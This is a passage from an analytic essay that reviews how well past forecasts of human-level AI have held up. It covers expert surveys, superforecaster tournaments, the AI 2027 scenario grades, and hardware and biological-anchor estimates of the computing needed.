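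The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. GPT-4.5 has not settled the bet, because the rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. Still, Kurzweil's forecast looks much better than Simon's.

These men gave dates without ranges, so their forecasts can only be right or wrong. Their fame also makes the field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser, who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that people often exaggerate it. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, almost all of them expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years.

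By 2006, many researchers were even more doubtful. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a vote held that year at a conference marking fifty years of AI research. Of the 123 respondents, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Only nine expected machines to do this by 2031.

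### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The study shows how people choose dates, but not how often their ranges were right, because Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

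The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. More than a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That distance is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their careers. The study also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

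The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. The column the study used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning roughly an expert's unexplained opinion. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had explained some predictions but not others. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

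Armstrong then divided the predictors by profession.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each row has few predictions, but the groups clearly differ. People who worked on AGI expected it soonest, which could mean that they knew more or that optimists had chosen the job. After the correction, every group except the last still favors dates 10 to 25 years away.

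Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, all because their dates were too early. Until human-level AI arrives, no prediction can be shown to be too late, so a count of failures will make forecasters look too optimistic even if most of them are too pessimistic.

The habit of predicting human-level AI "in about twenty years" also doesn't prove that any particular date is wrong. Someone who said it in 2012 was predicting 2032, which many forecasters would now consider reasonable.

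### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom were among the first to ask many researchers for a range of dates. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term they used in place of "human-level", and defined it as a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked for the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The table shows the median answers.

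| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All replies | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

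The overall median was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The overall figure is earlier because people from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies. People who thought the subject was silly may also have ignored the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether those who stayed out held different views.

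The average answers were much later than the medians, at 2036, 2081 and 2183. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise an average a lot while hardly affecting the median. With about 163 answers to the 50% question, one answer of 5000 instead of 2040 would have moved the average 18 years later.

These averages left out the people who ticked "never". For the 50% date, 4% did so, and for the 90% date, 16.5% did, or 28 people. If those 28 were counted as later than everyone else, the 90% median would probably fall after 2075.

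The 10% date, 2022, passed without HLMI, as should happen with nine in ten such dates. The 50% date is fourteen years away. The range from 2022 to 2075 still looks sensible, but it is too early to score. The wording will make it hard to score even later, and Müller and Bostrom came to think they should have said what they meant by "most" professions.

An older and much smaller survey is easier to check. The median dates from 21 people surveyed at a 2009 AGI conference were 2030 for a machine passing the exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the Turing test in 2025, fifteen years earlier than the median forecast, even though the respondents were among the most enthusiastic people in the field.

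### The milestones of 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Her survey is the best test of past ranges because it has dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI doing each task, and AI has since done many of them.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023. By his count, six of the tasks had come earlier than the median date and six were late, so the researchers' dates were not consistently too early or too late. He found only one task outside its range. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it hadn't.

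His table gives dates for eleven tasks that AI had completed, and all eleven fall inside the forecast ranges. Including Angry Birds, which fell outside its range, the count is eleven out of twelve. An 80% interval should contain the outcome nine or ten times out of twelve, so these ranges were wide enough and perhaps a little too wide. But the count was made after seven years, so it can include only tasks whose forecasts could be judged by then.

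Levermore (2023) had scored the same forecasts a few months earlier. He judged that ten of the 32 tasks were done, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their waiting times had been 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or shorter by the same factor (0.29).

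A score of 0.21 is decent but not impressive. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The researchers were good at judging the overall pace but less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly new people. Alexander found nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, all before the median forecast date. The researchers surveyed had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that task was 2027. ChatGPT completed five more tasks about three months after the survey ended, and the researchers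 had expected those to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that the researchers were choosing numbers that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and that they would have chosen similar numbers in any year. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date for a typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had given the same number of years both times, and not at all if they had given the same date. If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey succeeded partly by luck, because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

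Neither scoring covers the last three years, but two of the hardest tasks on the 2016 list are now easy to check. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2031. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, well above the best human score. The researchers also gave AI a 10% chance of proving new theorems good enough for the top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. AI did so this year, at the early edge of the range and forty years before the median date.

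The survey's dates for human-level AI can't be scored yet, but they show that forecasters may put little thought into such numbers. The researchers gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet the change of wording moved the median by 77 years.

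### Superforecasters and short-range forecasts

Forecasting skill might improve predictions about AI even though knowledge of AI did not. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 of them joined 89 experts in a four-month tournament in 2022, in which participants tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

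According to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a 2.3% forecast for an event that happens scores −5.4, while a 50% guess scores −1. One bad miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

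The tournament's forecasts of advanced AI can't be scored yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. If advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters now expect, it will fall before both intervals, even though each spans at least 68 years.

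Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it was 7 points too high.

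Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts covering the previous eighteen months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
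| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, yet the outcome fell inside his range for only three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

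Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, though it looks tiny, and a model that keeps improving at that rate will soon go from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

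Most forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve a famous open problem in mathematics than it did. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for this, with the seven Millennium Prize problems as examples. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. In November, Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

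### AI 2027 and Kokotajlo's median

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, checked them in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. They estimated an overall pace of about 65%, then raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%.

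The total combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The total also depends on how the results are averaged. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category, would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%.

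The scenario has AI go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51, which puts the same events between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would fall between August 2027 and December 2028. An error of a year or so is small for a scenario that many people considered absurdly fast. But the authors graded their own work, and the early months were the easiest to predict. The grades don't yet cover the prediction that superintelligence will follow within a year of automated programming.

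Kokotajlo's own median date has moved in both directions. The table uses his group's strict definition of AGI, the level of top human experts.

| When he made the forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2027 |
| Early 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| November 2026 | Close to the end of 2027 |

The dates before April come from the AI Futures Project's own history. The last one is approximate because in November Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave only a shared range, a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that Lifland also moved his forecast later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

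The April change shows how much a median can depend on one judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had previously thought an AI would need to complete three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year. He also estimated that the length of task AIs could complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

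A forecaster who learns things should change his mind, though critics sometimes treat such changes as a sign that he doesn't know what he is doing. If he is unbiased, nobody should be able to guess in advance which way he will change it, so a long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Anyone who expected another fall after the first could have made a better forecast than the site's.

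Kokotajlo's medians have all fallen between 2027 and 2030, well inside the 80% interval he gave in early 2026. People who followed only the median saw him change his mind repeatedly, even though his range hardly needed to change.

A narrower forecast from the same group did fail quickly. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published models of how much AI would speed up its own development. Even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. That month, they concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that this had already happened. METR's figure is uncertain, so the miss may be smaller than it looks, but it was made by full-time forecasters using a detailed model to look three months ahead.

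### Abilities and their effects

Forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores may still overestimate how soon it will replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called this prediction "way early". AI became good at reading scans, and Hinton says US authorities have approved about a hundred systems for the task. But cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans. He also admitted that he had assumed all radiologists were like one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to anyone.

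Hinton, like Simon, saw a machine do one part of a job and underestimated the rest. Forecasters in 2025 mostly avoided this mistake. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

Revenue is an economic measure, but like benchmark scores, it has grown faster than forecast. Even *AI 2027* predicted too little, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected. His median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks could be too high.

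An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### How wide and in which direction

Only a few sets of published ranges have enough outcomes to count.

| Forecasts | Outcomes decided | Inside the range | Earlier | Later |
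|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2016, tasks decided by 2023 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers in 2022, tasks done by 2023 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Todd in 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In ten of the eleven misses, the result came earlier than forecast. This is weaker evidence that forecasters expect too little than the count suggests, because the misses are not independent. At least four of the eight in the 2022 survey came from one product, ChatGPT, and most of the others reflect the same advance in language models. The second row also leaves out tasks that AI hadn't done by 2023, which are the only ones that could turn out to be late.

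How wide a range should be depends partly on whether the misses are linked. A forecaster's errors on 32 tasks will mostly cancel out if some tasks come early and others late, but not if a single technique makes twenty of them come early. Human-level AI requires many abilities together, so a technique that speeds up many of them could bring its date forward, and a single missing ability could delay it.

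For benchmarks and other tests with checkable answers, the record since 2022 is a good reason to put more probability on early dates than feels natural, but it supports a smaller shift for human-level AI. Making the forecast date for automating all office work earlier by as much as people misjudged FrontierMath would assume that office work resembles a mathematics exam.

The late end of the range has hardly been tested. In 2016, Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, or 2026 to 2136, for a machine that could learn 95% of occupations within six months and do each as well as a typical paid worker. No machine can do that yet, so his early limit has held, but his late limit can't be proved wrong until 2136.

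## Hardware: how much computing is needed and when it is available

Many of the researchers who answered the surveys may have chosen dates that felt right. A forecaster can instead calculate a date from hardware, as some people have done since the 1970s. She estimates how much computing a human-level system needs, projects how much a fixed budget will buy in each future year, and finds the first year when it will buy enough.

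Estimates of the need usually span several orders of magnitude, so the method gives a range of dates:

width of the range in years = orders of magnitude of uncertainty ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If the highest estimate of the computing needed for human-level AI is a thousand times the lowest, the estimates span three orders of magnitude. If the computing a budget can buy grows tenfold every two years, the range of dates is six years wide, because each order of magnitude takes two years.

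### Hall's calculation

In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), J. Storrs Hall estimated that a human-equivalent machine needs 10 to 10,000 teraops, or trillions of operations a second. Kurzweil had estimated 10,000 teraops, while other estimates, such as Moravec's, were a hundred to a thousand times lower. Hall thought the estimates were consistent because Kurzweil assumed that a computer would have to simulate the brain in some detail, whereas Moravec assumed that programmers could use more efficient methods to reproduce what whole groups of brain cells do.

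He then extrapolated what two budgets would buy.

| Year | Teraops for $1,000 | Teraops for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The amount of computing that each budget buys grows a thousandfold every decade. On this curve, $1,000 buys 10 teraops in about 2013 and 10,000 teraops in about 2023. The range is ten years wide because the amount of computing needed is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which equals a decade of growth.

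A budget of $1 million buys a thousand times as much computing as $1,000, so it moves both dates a decade earlier, to about 2003 and 2013, and the gap between them stays the same. Hall thought the larger budget was realistic because a good decision-maker would be worth at least that much to a company. He concluded that the hardware for efficient programs already existed and wrote, "We only need to know how to program it."

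Hardware improved more slowly than Hall expected, and his curve was already too high when he published it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech built in 2004 for about $6 million, a record low price for its speed of just over 10 teraops. Hall's curve implies that the same money should have bought about 95 teraops.

By 2020 the gap was larger. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists a chip that performed about 100 teraops and cost about $10,000. That is 10 teraops for $1,000, a hundredth of Hall's figure for 2020. The low end of Hall's $1,000 range therefore arrived as much as seven years late, and the high end still hasn't arrived. But $1 million would have bought about 10,000 teraops of these chips in 2020, enough to meet even Kurzweil's estimate. So a company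 could afford enough hardware for any estimate in Hall's range, but human-level AI still did not exist.

The speed of improvement affects the range as much as the estimate of the need does. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) writes the method as a formula:

T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log R

The number of years until hardware matches the human brain in computing per dollar depends on how much computing the brain does per dollar, based on human wages of about $100 an hour, how much hardware currently provides per dollar, and how fast hardware improves. The first two estimates together were uncertain by about three and a half orders of magnitude. If hardware improves by 16% a year, the slow end of its recent pace, the match comes in −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means that the date has already passed. At the long-run pace of 78% a year, the same estimates give −4 to 11 years,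 a range about a quarter as wide.

### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how much computing is needed to match the brain. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 teraops.

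Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its chips did the work of a general computer running at about 3 teraops, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

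His forecast of processing power was nearly right. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner reached 1,000 teraops. He also expected $1,000 machines to reach 100 teraops in the 2020s. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 performs about 83 teraops, or roughly 50 per $1,000, which is about half of what he had forecast 24 years earlier.

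Yet human-level AI did not come by 2010. AI researchers given Roadrunner for a year would not have known what program to run on it. Moravec had not expected AI to arrive with the first large enough supercomputer. He thought it would have to wait for affordable hardware, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running at 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected such machines to become cheap.

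His hardware dates also depended on changing estimates of the brain's computing power. In 1974 he put it at about one teraop and thought an Apollo-scale project could build such a computer in ten years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 teraops by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 teraops. Both ways of scaling the same measurement are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of ten.

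Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed with the whole approach. He thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Those computers turned out to be far too weak for the methods that eventually worked, as Moravec had argued, but McCarthy was right that enough hardware would not produce AI by itself.

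### How much computing the brain does

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report, which Open Philanthropy commissioned to help forecast AI. He compared four ways of estimating how fast a computer must be to match the brain:

- adding up the computing needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail
- scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina
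- calculating how much computing the brain's energy supply could support
- measuring how much information moves between parts of the brain

He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. (10¹³ is a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or 10 teraops.) He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall within his range, which spans four orders of magnitude. Hall's range spanned three, so fourteen more years of research had not narrowed the estimate.

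Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough with the right software, and the minimum needed could be much lower. He also assumed that the computer had enough memory and could move data quickly. Without these, fast processors sit idle. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the strengths of all its connections, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

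### Running a system and training it

Hall and Moravec calculated the computing needed to run a human-level system. Developers now create AI systems by training them on large amounts of data, which takes far more computing than running the finished system once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

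This is part of the reason that computers as powerful as the brain did not produce human-level AI. Training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. An estimate of the training needed therefore includes some of the difficulty of creating that software, which partly answers McCarthy's objection.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the Open Philanthropy report that Yudkowsky attacked, estimates the computing needed to train transformative AI. It uses several *biological anchors*. Each is an assumption that training will take roughly as much computing as some natural process, or as a neural network whose size is based on the brain would need.

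The lowest anchor is the computing a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised the central estimate to about 10²⁷ because AI learns less efficiently than people. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

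The highest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a brain like a tiny worm's that performed 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Between these extremes, she considered an artificial neural network that performs about ten times as many operations a second as the brain. The computing needed to train it is

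operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Seconds per example is how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that learns to run a research project might have to wait months. If each example lasts a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computation. The length of an example was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty.

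| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples lasting seconds or minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, examples lasting hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Neural network, examples lasting months or years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
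| Evolution | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Carlsmith thought a computer running at 10¹⁵ operations a second was probably fast enough to match the brain. That computer would need about 300 million years to perform 10³¹ operations. Developers train models in months by using many thousands of chips at once.

To get dates, Cotra projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how fast methods would improve, and how much a company or government would pay for one training run. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, summarised the result in *AI Timelines*, giving a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

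### What happened to Cotra's dates

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed.

Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with data from Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Her hardware projection was fairly close, since her figures implied that physical training compute would grow by a factor of a little under 3 a year and it grew by about 3.6. Most of the error came from methods, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she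 assumed.

The growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. In 2020 the largest models were about twelve orders of magnitude short of the middle of Cotra's range. At growth of 3.6 times a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, closing that gap would take about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7 times a year, or just over one order, it would take about 12 years, until 2032. More detailed calculations gave similar results. A 2023 update of Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson had a median of 2043, and according to the retrospective, the same model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates.

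Cotra's range of dates was too narrow, even though her lowest and highest anchors were seventeen orders of magnitude apart. She had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out in advance that her model used a single fixed number for each growth rate. It therefore converted the uncertainty about how much computing is needed into years using a rate that was itself wrong. A forecaster who uses the formula for width should also try it with several growth rates.

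### Whether the brain is a sound yardstick

The brain's computing power is enough for human intelligence, at least in a system organised the way the brain is. A machine built differently might need far more or far less. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation by hand performs less than one instruction a second, while the brain's computing power is equivalent to 100 trillion instructions a second. A pocket calculator is therefore better than a person at arithmetic despite having a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, but people are still better at learning from little experience.

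Whether Cotra's low estimate, the lifetime anchor, has failed depends on what counts as human-level AI. Multiplying GPT-3's training compute of about 10²³ operations by 10.7 a year for six years gives the equivalent of roughly 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, a hundred times her estimate for that anchor. If Chen and colleagues are right that models had reached human-level intelligence by February 2026, the lifetime anchor was many orders of magnitude closer than the evolution anchor, though Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. But if human-level AI has to transform the economy, 10²⁹ operations have not been enough.

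Some newer forecasts no longer use the comparison with brains. AI Futures Project uses AI's measured time horizons, meaning the length of tasks it can complete, to estimate the effective compute needed for AI to replace a company's programmers. This method has the advantage of being based on existing AI systems, and forecasters can check it every few months. They still have to judge how long a task AI must be able to complete.

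Comparison with the brain is still useful as a rough check. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but values it for setting limits on the date. This more modest use depends heavily on whether the highest anchor is an upper limit.

### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

Evolution produced human intelligence, so it seems that repeating all the computing in evolution should be enough to produce it again. Cotra thought much less would probably be enough. Evolution kept far more animals alive than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival often depended on luck, which made it a poor test of intelligence. Researchers could use smaller populations and better tests. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, used less computing in its entire training than animal brains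 did in one second of evolution, yet it was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

Still, she gave a 10% chance that 2020 methods would need more computing than the evolution anchor, and said 25% would be defensible. One reason is that she counted only the computing inside nervous systems. Someone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' physical world in enough detail for intelligence to be useful. For early animals with only a few neurons, simulating the rest of the body could take more computing than simulating the nervous system.

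Evolution on Earth may also have been unusually lucky, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom examine in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). If intelligent life evolved on only one in a million suitable planets, people would still find themselves on a planet where it had, because the others would have no observers. But a researcher who reran the process would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷.

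The evolution anchor is therefore a high estimate, not an upper limit. If computing keeps growing about tenfold a year, as it has recently, an error of six orders of magnitude would move the late end of the range by only about six years. If growth slowed, the same error would move it much further. No anchor covers the possibility that present methods can't reach human level with any amount of computing, so a forecaster should also give that some probability.

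### Growth in training compute and its limits

Physical training compute has recently grown about 3.6 times a year because computing has become cheaper, budgets have grown and training runs have become longer. Hall kept the budget fixed and waited for prices to fall. AI companies have instead raised their budgets, which increases compute faster but can't continue indefinitely. Training runs also can't keep getting longer, because a company that trains for several years will fall behind a rival that starts later with better chips.

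Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 took five years earlier. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 400 times larger than Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training runs would have to grow a little over threefold a year to reach that size, so the physical limits Epoch AI examined would allow roughly the recent pace of growth until the end of the decade.

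Electricity supply is one of the tightest limits on computing. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in 2025 that the largest training runs would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, while a large nuclear reactor produces about one. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that all the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of about 108 gigawatts, so a single run could use 4% to 15% of that power while it lasted. A developer could spread a run across several sites to avoid overloading one local grid, but would need very fast connections between them.

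Chip manufacturing also limits how much computing is available. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory. The memory matters because, as Carlsmith noted, a processor can do nothing while it waits for data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the supply of packaging and memory to limit chip production more than the supply of processors.

Developers may also run short of text to train on. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train on images, video and AI-generated material. The benefit of these sources is harder to predict than the output of power stations, so the data limit is the least certain.

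### What happens to the range if growth slows

The table shows when enough effective compute would be available for a single training run to reach each of Cotra's anchors, at different growth rates. It starts from 10²⁹ operations at the end of 2026, in terms of 2020 methods, and rounds the current pace to a factor of ten a year.

| Anchor | Orders still needed | Current pace throughout | Current pace until the end of 2030, then half | Half the current pace from now |
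|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short examples (10³¹) | 2 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Neural network, long examples (10³⁸) | 9 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 | End of 2044 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 12 | End of 2038 | End of 2046 | End of 2050 |

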